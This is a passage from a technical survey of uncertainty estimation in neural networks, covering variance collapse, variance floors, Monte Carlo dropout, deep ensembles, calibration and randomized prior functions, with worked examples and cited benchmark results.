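On a standard naval propulsion dataset, the faithful loss gave a root mean squared error of 0.025, against 0.533 for the ordinary loss and 0.159 for the beta-weighted loss with β = 0.5. But a better mean does not stop the variance collapsing. On 506 records of Boston house prices, the faithful network's negative log-likelihood was 17.4, while a network that gave a variance of 1 everywhere scored 0.97. Stirn and colleagues report that their method won or tied on likelihood for all eleven datasets, though this excludes competitors with significantly less accurate means. They also acknowledge that their method's mean can never be better than that of a network trained on squared error alone, which the beta-weighted loss occasionally beats.

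Jordahn and colleagues address collapse by fitting the variance on different data from the mean. They train an ordinary network on squared error, freeze it, and collect its errors on a held-out set. The network has not trained on those examples, so memorisation cannot shrink these errors to zero. They then fit a simple variance function to the features in each layer of the frozen network and average the resulting predictive distributions. Earlier layers are useful because the last layer may discard information that isn't needed to predict the mean. If one input determines the mean and another determines only the noise, the network can discard the second without predicting the mean any less accurately.

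The table gives some of their results. For a fair comparison, they used the same held-out data to rescale the variances of the other methods by a constant.

| Test negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | Ordinary loss | Beta-weighted | Faithful | Held-out fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy of small molecules | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Polarisability of small molecules | −1.36 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
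| Age from photographs | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| California house prices | 0.546 | 0.434 | 0.494 | 0.519 |

The held-out fit had the best likelihood on 10 of 13 prediction tasks, and on one molecular task it beat the other methods with only 200 held-out examples. The beta-weighted loss was best on the other three. Before rescaling, the beta-weighted network scored 12.1 on the photographs and the faithful network scored 104, so neither loss had prevented collapse.

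These repairs all concern the variance where there are data. A held-out set, like a calibration set, normally contains no errors from unfamiliar regions. When Jordahn and colleagues used the variances to tell familiar molecules from those in another collection, the held-out fit did about as well as the other methods.

### What a variance floor does

A variance floor is a fixed minimum for the predicted variance. It usually takes one of three forms. In the formulas below, z is the network's raw output, c is the floor, and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is a smooth function that is always positive.

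- **Added constant:** σ² = softplus(z) + c. Seitzer and colleagues use c = 10⁻⁸. Haq (2026), in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, adds 10⁻³ to the standard deviation instead, which makes the minimum variance 10⁻⁶.
- **Clipped log-variance:** log σ² = max(z, log c). Below the floor, the variance no longer responds to small changes in z, so training examples there stop adjusting it.
- **Learned bound:** log σ² = m + softplus(z − m), where training also sets the minimum m. The result is close to z when z is far above m, and close to m when z is far below it.

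The learned bound comes from Chua and colleagues, who also apply a matching upper bound. A small penalty pulls the two bounds together, so they stay near the lowest and highest variances the network predicts on its training data. Chua and colleagues report that this helped significantly.

With a floor of c, the weight 1/σ² can never exceed 1/c, and the loss for one example can never fall below ½ log c. The variance therefore cannot collapse to zero, and the gradients for the mean cannot grow without limit as the fit improves. A floor of 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero but still allows a weight of 100 million. A floor of 0.01 limits the weight to 100, and on the sine curve it would reduce the 800-fold difference between regions to 8-fold. However, it also forces the predicted standard deviation to be at least 0.1, even where the true noise is 0.01.

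A floor limits a KL penalty in the same way. If the agent's policy and the reference policy have the same variance σ² and their mean actions differ by 0.5, the penalty is 0.5²/(2σ²). The penalty is 125,000 when the variance is one millionth, and 12.5 when a floor keeps the variance at 0.01.

The floor keeps the penalty manageable, but it adds no information about where data are lacking. Suppose the variance has collapsed at two inputs outside the training data but is still correct at two inputs similar to that data.

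| Input | No floor | Floor of 0.01 | Floor of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, noisier | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Familiar, less noisy | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Off-data, near the training data | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Off-data, far away | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With a floor of 0.01, the two off-data inputs have the same variance, although one is much farther from the data, and the network's predictions still appear more certain at both than at the familiar inputs. Raising the floor to 0.05 removes this false advantage in certainty by making all four variances equal, which also erases the correct difference between the familiar inputs. No choice of c can do better, because each form of floor applies the same non-decreasing function to the raw output at every input. Such a function can bring two variances closer together or make them equal, but it cannot reverse their order. Recalibration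 with a single curve has the same limit. A floor can therefore stop numerical explosions while leaving a reference policy too confident in unfamiliar states. This is consistent with the reinforcement learning experiments of Rudner and colleagues, in which a floor did not make training succeed.

Chua and colleagues use the bounded variance to represent noise. They train several networks on different resamples of the data so that disagreement between the networks' predictions can represent epistemic uncertainty. They do not rely on the variance to detect unfamiliar states, and their upper bound keeps it from rising much above the highest level predicted on the training data, even away from that data.

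## Why Monte Carlo dropout does not track the amount of evidence

With Monte Carlo dropout, the spread between passes through the network depends on the learned weights and on the drop rate, the fraction of units switched off. Ordinary dropout training does not systematically reduce this spread as the amount of data grows. In a simple model, the variance stays the same when the data increase a thousandfold.

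### The procedure and its Bayesian interpretation

Gal and Ghahramani applied dropout before every layer of weights and drew a new mask, a random choice of units to switch off, for each pass. They added a constant, τ⁻¹, for observation noise. They used 1,000 passes for their plots, but ten gave a reasonable estimate.

Gal and Ghahramani claim that Monte Carlo dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which updates a prior distribution over the weights with the data to get a posterior. The exact posterior of a neural network is intractable, so variational inference approximates it with the member of a simpler family of distributions that is closest to it in KL divergence. In the family Gal and Ghahramani use, the weights leaving a unit are either all at their learned values or all zero, as under a dropout mask. They show that ordinary dropout training with weight decay, a penalty on squared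 weights, approximately minimises this divergence. The posterior it approximates is that of a deep Gaussian process, in which each layer is a Gaussian process that takes the previous layer's output as its input.

An approximation in this sense is the closest member of a chosen family, and it can still be far from the posterior. If the drop rate is fixed at 0.1, every member of the family sets each unit to zero with probability 0.1, however much data there is.

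*Variational Bayesian Dropout Pitfalls and Fixes* (2018) finds that the derivation's variational objective is ill-defined, because the dropout distribution puts all its probability on isolated points while the posterior is continuous. It proposes a replacement for the KL divergence that avoids this problem. However, a sounder derivation would not change the output of a trained network, so the behaviour of the variance needs separate study.

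### A model with one weight

Suppose a model predicts y as wx, and the least-squares weight is 2. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 multiplies the weight by a random factor, which is 0 with probability 0.1 and 1/0.9 otherwise. Dividing by 0.9 keeps the average factor at 1, and its variance is 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The squared error, averaged over the masks, is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-wx_i)^2 \;+\; 0.111\,w^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^2$$

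The second term penalises large weights and moves the minimum from 2 to 2/1.111, or 1.8. At input 1, the trained model outputs 2 on about nine passes in ten and 0 on the rest. The mean is 1.8 and the variance is 0.111 × 3.24, or 0.36.

The data enter this calculation only through averages, so the variance is 0.36 whether there are 10 data points or 10,000. If the noise variance is 1 and every training input equals 1, Bayesian regression under a flat prior gives a variance of 1/n for n data points, which is 0.1 with 10 points and 0.0001 with 10,000. The dropout variance is therefore 3.6 times too large with 10 points and 3,600 times too large with 10,000.

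The dropout variance can also be too small. If the least-squares weight were 0, the variance would be 0 even after a single observation, because switching off a weight of zero does not change the output.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, analyse a similar model that estimates an average by adding up many weights. They find that the variance depends on the drop rate, the number of units and the square of the estimated value, but not on the amount of data or its noise. With a drop rate of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 2.2% of the estimate for 500 units and 0.22% for 50,000, so making this model 100 times wider makes it look ten times more certain.

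They checked the formula on two datasets of 3,200 numbers with an average of 10, one with a noise standard deviation of 1 and the other with 10. The formula predicts a dropout variance of 0.050 for both, and trained networks gave 0.058 and 0.076. The true variance of the average is about 0.0003 for the first dataset and 0.03 for the second, a hundredfold difference that the dropout variance barely reflects.

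Verdoja and Kyrki also trained a larger, non-linear network on noisy data whose average was 0.5 at every input. When the last layer had a bias, a constant added to the output, training set the bias to 0.5 and the network's weights to zero, which removed all the dropout variance. Without the bias, the variance was the same at every input and grew with the drop rate. The data were the same in both cases, so the difference in variance came entirely from the architecture.

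### The duplication lemma

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that duplicating the dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, whatever the network's architecture. Their Lemma 1 assumes a fixed drop rate and a network that minimises its average loss over the data and the dropout masks, plus a regulariser that depends only on the weights. Copying every example leaves the average loss the same, so the same weights minimise the objective, and with the same drop rate they give the same spread of outputs. A Bayesian model that treats the copies as new independent observations would become more certain.

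Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely arrive as exact copies. New examples can change the weights, which can raise or lower the variance. The lemma shows that the method has no built-in count of the evidence, so the variance can fall as data arrive only if the fitted function changes. In a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units, they found that the dropout spread did not shrink as they added data, while an ensemble trained on resampled data behaved much more reasonably.

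In a 2016 workshop paper, Osband distinguished "uncertainty" (epistemic) from "risk" (aleatoric). The dropout variance in the linear models measures neither, because it does not fall with more data or track the noise. An agent that explores by sampling from the dropout distribution can keep choosing inferior actions indefinitely.

### Scaling the regularisation with the data

One reply is that the lemma leaves out part of the Bayesian derivation. In Gal and Ghahramani's objective, the weight penalty is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of data points. Duplicating the dataset halves the penalty and changes the solution, so the lemma does not apply.

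The change goes the wrong way, though. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 thesis, solves dropout exactly for linear regression with a standard normal prior on the weights. In the one-weight example, its formula gives a variance of

$$0.36\left(\frac{N}{N+1}\right)^2$$

This rises from 0.30 with 10 data points to 0.36 with 10,000. With more data, the prior pulls the weight less strongly toward zero, so the weight and the dropout variance both grow.

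In Gal and Ghahramani's formulas, the noise variance τ⁻¹ is proportional to N times the weight decay. If a user keeps the weight decay and the prior fixed as data accumulate, the implied noise variance grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. A consistent model therefore requires scaling the weight-decay penalty, but doing so doesn't make the spread between masks shrink.

### Tuning the drop rate

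A better reply is to let the dropout rate fall as the data grow. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) concede that with a fixed rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which would ruin the fit. They instead learn the rate by gradient descent along with the weights. An ordinary dropout mask is either 0 or 1, which gives no usable gradient for the rate, so they replace it with a continuous random value that is usually close to 0 or 1. Their objective adds a term that pulls the rate toward 0.5, but the term's influence shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, so more data let the rate fall toward 0.

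This removes the lemma's assumption of a fixed rate. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best drop rate goes to zero as the amount of data grows without limit, so the dropout distribution collapses to a single point, as the exact posterior does. But it may collapse at the wrong speed. The table applies the chapter's formulas to the one-weight model, with noise variance 1, every input equal to 1 and a least-squares weight of 2.

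| Variance at input 1 | 1 data point | 10 data points | 10,000 data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian, standard normal prior | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Drop rate 0.1, no weight penalty | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Drop rate 0.1, penalty scaled with data | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Tuned drop rate, penalty scaled with data | 0.20 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | practically 0 |

With ten data points, the tuned variance is about two million times too small. Under dropout, the weight can only be its learned value or zero, so the tuned dropout rate depends on how plausible zero still is. Ten observations averaging 2 make zero very implausible, but they leave the weight uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, and a distribution with only two values cannot represent that range.

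Large networks behave differently, because no single weight matters much and the pull toward a dropout rate of 0.5 grows with the number of units. Gal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on points from a noisy straight line. The tuned rates started near 0.5 with 10 points and were still between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The epistemic standard deviation fell as data accumulated, so tuning had the intended effect. Gal and colleagues compared the estimated noise with its true value of 1 but did not similarly check the size of the epistemic part. Osband and colleagues object that the method does not guarantee how fast the variance converges or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference.

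The tuning objective isn't always a reliable guide. In one test in *Deep Insights*, it ranked a drop rate of 0.5 above no dropout, although no dropout gave the better likelihood on test data. The mismatch disappeared at two other assumed noise levels, and also with a thousand times more data.

Gal and colleagues also tested the method on an agent learning to balance a pendulum on a cart. The epistemic uncertainty of the agent's model fell over successive episodes, but its total reward only matched that of an earlier version with a fixed drop rate of 0.1. The experiment therefore does not show that better uncertainty estimates improved learning.

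In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) searched over dropout rates and layer sizes while also penalising uncertain predictions in the loss. On an artificial two-class problem, their best search reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.2 to 3.4 percentage points. However, a rate found this way stays fixed until someone repeats the search, which is impractical for an agent that gathers data continuously.

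### Good results in practice

Dropout has done well on standard benchmarks. In Gal and Ghahramani's comparison with two other approximate Bayesian methods, it had the best test log-likelihood on all ten regression datasets. Later comparisons may have understated its performance. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines*, found that researchers had often trained their own models to convergence but stopped the baselines after a fixed number of steps. Gal and Ghahramani also report considerable gains from training dropout ten times longer.

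These scores measure the total predictive variance on test data that resemble the training data, so they do not refute the lemma. Gal and Ghahramani chose the noise constant τ⁻¹ to maximise the likelihood on validation data, so a large part of the variance was fitted to the size of the errors. On the Boston house prices, their network scored −2.46 with dropout (higher is better), and came close, at −2.59, with the drop rate set to zero, which leaves no spread between passes. When noise dominates the errors, a wrong epistemic variance barely changes the likelihood, just as it barely changes coverage.

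Gal and Ghahramani also trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extended the predictions beyond them. The dropout variance increased far from the data in networks with rectified linear units, as it does in a Gaussian process, but stayed bounded in networks with units whose output saturates. They attribute this difference to the kernels that the two networks approximate. Another possible reason is that the outputs of rectified linear networks can keep growing with the input, and dropout variance tends to grow with the output. Gal and Ghahramani also found that drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same uncertainty after full training, so the linear formulas do not carry over exactly to deep networks.

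Results from image classifiers are mixed. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* reported that epistemic uncertainty on MNIST fell steadily as training images were added, which is compatible with the lemma because the new images changed the fitted function. But for a given training set, uncertainty also fell as the network grew, even though a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. On CIFAR10, using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images worked worse than guessing for large networks trained on few images and for small networks trained on many.

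### Gaps between the data

Variance should also reflect the amount of evidence near each input. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* by comparing dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior. The target was a sine wave added to a random quadratic curve. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with no inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a drop rate of 0.15.

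The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network both gave wider intervals inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. The dropout networks' mean predictions differed across four random seeds, with squared errors from 0.14 to 0.33, but the variance was similarly flat each time. Across 100 seeds, squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156, so the fit depended heavily on the starting weights. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout variance was again constant, even though prediction errors inside the hole were large.

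When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the predictions of networks trained from different seeds, the intervals widened in the gap and beyond the data. Pooled networks trained without dropout matched the Bayesian models even more closely. The useful information about missing data therefore came mainly from differences between separately trained networks.

Djupskås and colleagues tested small networks on artificial problems, and they say that rejecting dropout altogether would need more experiments. They chose one drop rate and kept it fixed, so their results do not rule out that a rate tuned to each dataset would do better. However, each layer has one drop rate for all inputs. Tuning it can change the overall spread, but gives no direct way to raise the variance in a gap in the data while keeping it low near the data, as a reference policy requires.

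### Active learning from a few classes

An algorithm that selects its own training data can make such errors worse. Pop and Fulop (2018), in *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, used dropout uncertainty to choose which images of handwritten digits to have labelled. They started with a balanced set of 20 images and repeatedly added the ten most uncertain, up to 1,000. The algorithm kept selecting heavily from a few digits. The imbalance was worst within the first 100 images, when each label matters most.

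The algorithm does not seem to have oversampled these digits because they were harder to recognise. Pop and Fulop trained the same kind of network on all 60,000 available images and ranked the test images by its uncertainty. The network was not especially uncertain about the oversampled digits. The final models were also no better at recognising those digits, so the extra examples brought no visible benefit.

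Pop and Fulop then combined the predictions of three dropout networks with different random starting weights. The selection became more balanced and test accuracy improved, both on the digits and on CIFAR10. Choosing the ten highest-scoring images at once can produce near-duplicates, but the ensemble also chose ten at a time, so batching alone cannot explain the difference. They attribute the improvement to the separate networks finding different solutions. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it directly.

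Three networks also beat the single dropout network when they made predictions without dropout, but by less than when they used it. At the end of training, the three networks had a Brier score (a squared error for predicted probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.0244 with dropout passes and 0.0297 without. Dropout therefore improved the ensemble, even though it guided data collection poorly when used alone.

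## When the members of a deep ensemble agree without good reason

A deep ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between separately trained networks. This estimate is informative only if the networks disagree where data are lacking, and training does not ensure that they will. Each network is trained to fit the training data, and its loss has no term that rewards disagreeing with the others elsewhere.

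### From five predictions to one variance

Suppose M networks predict means μₘ(x) and variances σₘ²(x). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the ensemble as an equal mixture of M bell curves, which has the mean and variance

$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\sigma_m^2(x)+\mu_m^2(x)\big)-\mu_*^2(x)$$

This is the same sum of aleatoric and epistemic parts as in the law of total variance. The table applies the formulas to five members at three inputs. At each input the members' variances are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and the true mean is 2.

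| Input | Five means | Ensemble mean | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data | 2.0, 2.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Off-data, one member differs | 2.0, 2.4, 1.9, 2.2, 6.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.09 | 3.49 |
| Off-data, all members wrong together | 6.0, 6.4, 5.9, 6.2, 6.0 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

In the last row, the ensemble's uncertainty is as low as it is near the data, although its mean prediction is about six standard deviations from the truth. The formula depends only on the members' outputs, so it gives the same result whether they agree because of evidence or because they share an error.

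Five members can also agree by chance. Even if their means were independent draws from the right normal distribution, the estimated epistemic variance would be less than a quarter of its true value about 13% of the time, compared with about 2% for ten members. Adding members reduces this sampling error, but it does not help if all the networks extrapolate in the same way.

### Where disagreement comes from

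The loss of a neural network has many minima, and training that starts from different random weights can end in different minima. Shuffling the examples differently for each member also changes the path training takes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that these two sources of randomness were enough for good results.

Bootstrap resampling adds a third source of variation between members by training each one on its own dataset, drawn with replacement from the original. A resampled dataset of the original size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, because some are drawn more than once. In experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, resampling made the ensemble worse.

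Random starts can produce no disagreement in simpler models. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that regularised linear regression has a single minimum, which training reaches from any start. An ensemble of such models has zero epistemic variance everywhere, however little data the models were trained on.

A model with two weights shows what happens away from the training data. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let x₂ = 0 in every training example. The data then contain no information about w₂, and the gradient of the squared error with respect to w₂ is zero. Without regularisation, each member keeps its starting value of w₂. The ensemble's variance at the input (0, 1) is therefore 0.01 if the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1 if they have a standard deviation of 1. Programmers usually choose the size of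 the starting weights to make training stable, so there is no reason to expect either variance to measure ignorance well. With any weight decay, w₂ shrinks toward zero in every member, and so does the variance at (0, 1).

Resampling does not help in this example, because x₂ is still zero in every resampled dataset. Osband and colleagues describe a similar problem for an agent that has never received a reward. Every resample of its experience contains only zero rewards, so all members may learn to predict zero, even for states the agent has not visited. Resampling shows how much the fit depends on particular examples, so it gives little information about regions with no examples.

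The members of an ensemble usually disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, but not always. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. Its members agreed most on the letter I, which resembles the digit 1. They had all learned to recognise a vertical stroke, and nothing in the training data distinguished the letter from the digit.

### Evidence in favour of ensembles

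Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared an ensemble of five networks with Gal and Ghahramani's published results for Monte Carlo dropout on ten regression datasets. The ensemble had a lower, and so better, negative log-likelihood on eight, although several differences were small. The gap was large for naval propulsion (−5.63 for the ensemble against −3.80 for dropout) and for the energy needs of buildings (1.38 against 1.99).

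Part of this advantage probably comes from how the networks represent noise. Each ensemble member predicted a separate variance for each input, while the dropout networks added the same noise constant for every input. The ensemble's mean predictions were slightly less accurate than dropout's on most of the datasets, so its better likelihoods came from the variances.

Ensembles also did better on images. On ImageNet, going from one network to five reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and the negative log-likelihood from 0.959 to 0.809. Ten networks reached 18.7% and 0.789, so most of the gain came from the first five. In the test with letters, the ensemble's uncertainty grew quickly as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added members, while dropout still gave some letters predictions with almost full confidence, even with many passes.

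Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, cite a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that ensembles are less overconfident than other methods on shifted data, meaning data that differs from the training set. That advantage is only relative, and in later regression tests by Gustafsson and colleagues, every method tested, including ensembles, became highly overconfident on many shifted datasets.

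Newer benchmarks do not clearly show that other methods are better than ensembles. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.010 for its own single-network method, against 0.044 to 0.102 for the methods it was compared with. However, the ten competitors do not include an ordinary deep ensemble, so the result cannot show whether a single network is now better calibrated than an ensemble.

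### Averaging and calibration

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, show that averaging makes predictions less confident, which improves calibration only if the members were overconfident. For a yes-or-no outcome Y, coded as 1 or 0, and a predicted probability p, they define a score

$$DC(p) = \mathrm{E}\big[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\big]$$

The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the squared error to expect if p were correct. The score is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average of K members, it becomes

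$$DC(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} DC(p_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{E}\big[(p_i-p_j)^2\big]$$

The last term is positive whenever two members differ. If every member is calibrated, the ensemble is therefore underconfident, and it becomes more underconfident as the members disagree more.

The same thing can happen in regression. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and each of five members has an independent error in its mean, with variance 0.5. A calibrated member predicts a variance of 1.5, the sum of the noise and its own error. Averaging the five means reduces the error variance to 0.1, so the ensemble's squared error averages 1.1. But the mixture formula gives 1.9, because it adds the members' expected disagreement of 0.4 to the 1.5 they already predict. This counts the members' errors twice and leaves out the improvement from averaging.

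Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. They calibrated the networks by temperature scaling, which raises each predicted probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. They fitted the power on separate validation data.

| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (percentage points) | Negative log-likelihood |
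|---|---|---|---|
| Individual networks | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Individually calibrated networks | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble calibrated after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 |

The ordinary ensemble improved calibration because its members were overconfident. Calibrating the members first removed the overconfidence that had offset the effect of averaging, and the resulting ensemble was more than twice as badly calibrated as the ordinary one. Calibrating once, after averaging, kept the gain in accuracy and nearly eliminated the miscalibration.

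Like other forms of recalibration, this remedy depends on new data resembling the validation set. In another test, Rahaman and Thiery trained ensembles on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR10 and sorted the test photographs by distance from the training set. The predictions became less certain with distance, as they should, but accuracy fell faster than confidence, so overconfidence grew. An ensemble can therefore be underconfident near its training data and overconfident farther away. A single temperature cannot correct both faults, because it makes all predictions more confident or all of them less confident.

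### Comparison with a single larger network

The usual explanation for the success of ensembles is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar data. Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into the variance between members and the average uncertainty of the individual members. They trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR10 and three on ImageNet. They compared disagreement on the original test images with disagreement on shifted data, including newly collected and artificially corrupted images.

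Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as expected. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for original and shifted images. The differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Shifted images produced more disagreement only because more of them made the individual members uncertain. When Abe and colleagues checked exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, its variance was higher on unfamiliar data even when the noise was the same.

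They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the original CIFAR10 test images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set. Across many more models, ensembles did about as well on shifted data as a single network with the same performance on ordinary data would be expected to. Combining different architectures did not change this, and neither did Monte Carlo dropout.

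Abe and colleagues conclude that ensembles are a convenient way to improve predictions, but that disagreement among their members gives little protection against unfamiliar data. They advise caution in using this disagreement to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, a separation that exploration and active learning require.

This evidence has two limits. First, the tests covered only image classification, and the shifted images showed the same classes of object as the training images. A robot that enters a region its demonstrations never reached may face a much larger change, and in regression the variance a network predicts may extrapolate to almost any value. A classifier that loses confidence on a blurry photograph does not show that a regression network would do the same in an unfamiliar state. Second, an ordinary single network can match an ensemble's average prediction but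 cannot replace the ensemble in Thompson sampling, which needs several plausible functions to draw from.

### Why disagreement can shrink as models grow

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with several ensembles of M networks each and treats each ensemble's average prediction as though it came from one model. As M grows, every average approaches the expected prediction over all possible random starts, so the averages agree with one another. If single networks' predictions at some input have a variance of 4, averages of 16 networks have a variance of only 0.25. This happens even though the amount of data is the same and the individual networks disagree as much as before. Comparing only the averages misses the disagreement within each ensemble.

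Kirsch demonstrated this on a sine curve with four training points, using ten groups of networks and increasing the size of each group from one to 64. The variance between the groups shrank as they grew, even far from the data. He then took 24 networks trained on CIFAR10 and divided them into groups of different sizes, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. Larger groups disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, which were absent from the training data. Their disagreement was also slightly less useful for distinguishing the house numbers from familiar images.

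Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves somewhat like such a group, because it sums the outputs of many units and so averages over internal differences. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and varied the width of their two hidden layers. He measured disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions.

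| Width relative to the smallest network | Accuracy on digits | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing images | Detection of clothing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The last column gives the probability that a random clothing image causes more disagreement than a random digit. Accuracy hardly changed, but disagreement on the clothing images fell by half. Since it fell even more on the digits, the two kinds of image became slightly easier to tell apart. An algorithm that only ranks inputs by uncertainty would do no worse here, but one that uses the size of the uncertainty, as Thompson sampling does, would explore less with wide networks than with narrow ones trained on the same data.

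The ranking does not always survive, as the CIFAR10 results in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* showed.

These results are stronger evidence for the shrinkage than for its cause. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by selecting different subsets of its weights, and recovered most of the disagreement of a separately trained ensemble. This fits his hypothesis, but the procedure rewarded the subsets for being different, which by itself encourages disagreement. The extracted ensemble was also worse at detecting clothing images than the original wide network.

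Kirsch mentions another possible explanation, that under suitable conditions infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function. But if their initial outputs are not negligible, each trained network can keep part of its own starting function on inputs away from the data, as each member kept its w₂ in the two-weight example. Kirsch calls the connection with his hypothesis speculative.

### Adding a random prior to each member

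If training doesn't make members disagree off-data, the designer can build the disagreement in. Osband and colleagues do this with randomised prior functions:

1. Give each member a trainable network f with random starting weights.
2. Give the member its own version of the data, by adding noise to the targets or resampling the examples.
3. Draw a second random network p, and never change its weights.
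4. Train f so that the sum f + p fits the member's data.
5. Use f + p for predictions.

At the training inputs, the trainable network f learns to compensate for the fixed network p, so the members' sums f + p agree. Elsewhere the loss does not require this, and the different fixed networks can keep the members' predictions apart. The members therefore need not all predict zero in unvisited states, even after repeatedly observing zero reward.

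In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, this procedure samples from the exact Bayesian posterior. For one unknown weight w, measured n times with noise variance σ² and given a prior with mean 0 and variance λ, a member draws a prior weight w̃ from that prior. It adds fresh noise of variance σ² to every measurement yᵢ, to get ỹᵢ, and then minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\tilde y_i-w)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}(\tilde w-w)^2$$

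Writing w = w̃ + v, where v is the trained part, turns the second term into a penalty on v². This is the linear version of training f on top of a fixed p. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

$$w=\frac{\sum_i \tilde y_i+(\sigma^2/\lambda)\,\tilde w}{n+\sigma^2/\lambda}$$

This is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws, so w is Gaussian too. The added noise and the prior draws both average zero, which leaves a mean of Σyᵢ/(n + σ²/λ), the posterior mean. The noise contributes nσ² to the variance of the numerator, and the prior draw contributes σ⁴/λ. The variance of w is therefore

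$$\frac{n\sigma^2+\sigma^4/\lambda}{(n+\sigma^2/\lambda)^2}=\frac{1}{n/\sigma^2+1/\lambda}$$

which is the posterior variance. Each member is thus one draw from the posterior, and a large ensemble reproduces the whole distribution. Osband and colleagues prove the same result for any number of weights.

With σ² = λ = 1, the variance after ten measurements is 0.09. Unlike the dropout variance, it falls at the right rate as measurements are added. In the two-weight example, w₂ keeps its prior variance of 1 because the data contain no information about it.

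Both sources of randomness are necessary. Without noise on the targets, the variance after ten measurements would be 1/121, or 0.008, which is eleven times too small. Increasing the variance of the prior draws can correct this for one weight, but not for two weights with different amounts of evidence. If one weight has ten measurements and another has none, raising the variance of the prior draws from 1 to 11 gives the measured weight the correct variance of 0.09, but gives the unmeasured weight a variance of 11 instead of 1.

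Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. An ensemble with the correct mean cannot match the posterior distribution if its only randomness comes from the prior draws and the signal-to-noise ratio differs between input directions. Adding noise to the targets or resampling them supplies the missing variation.

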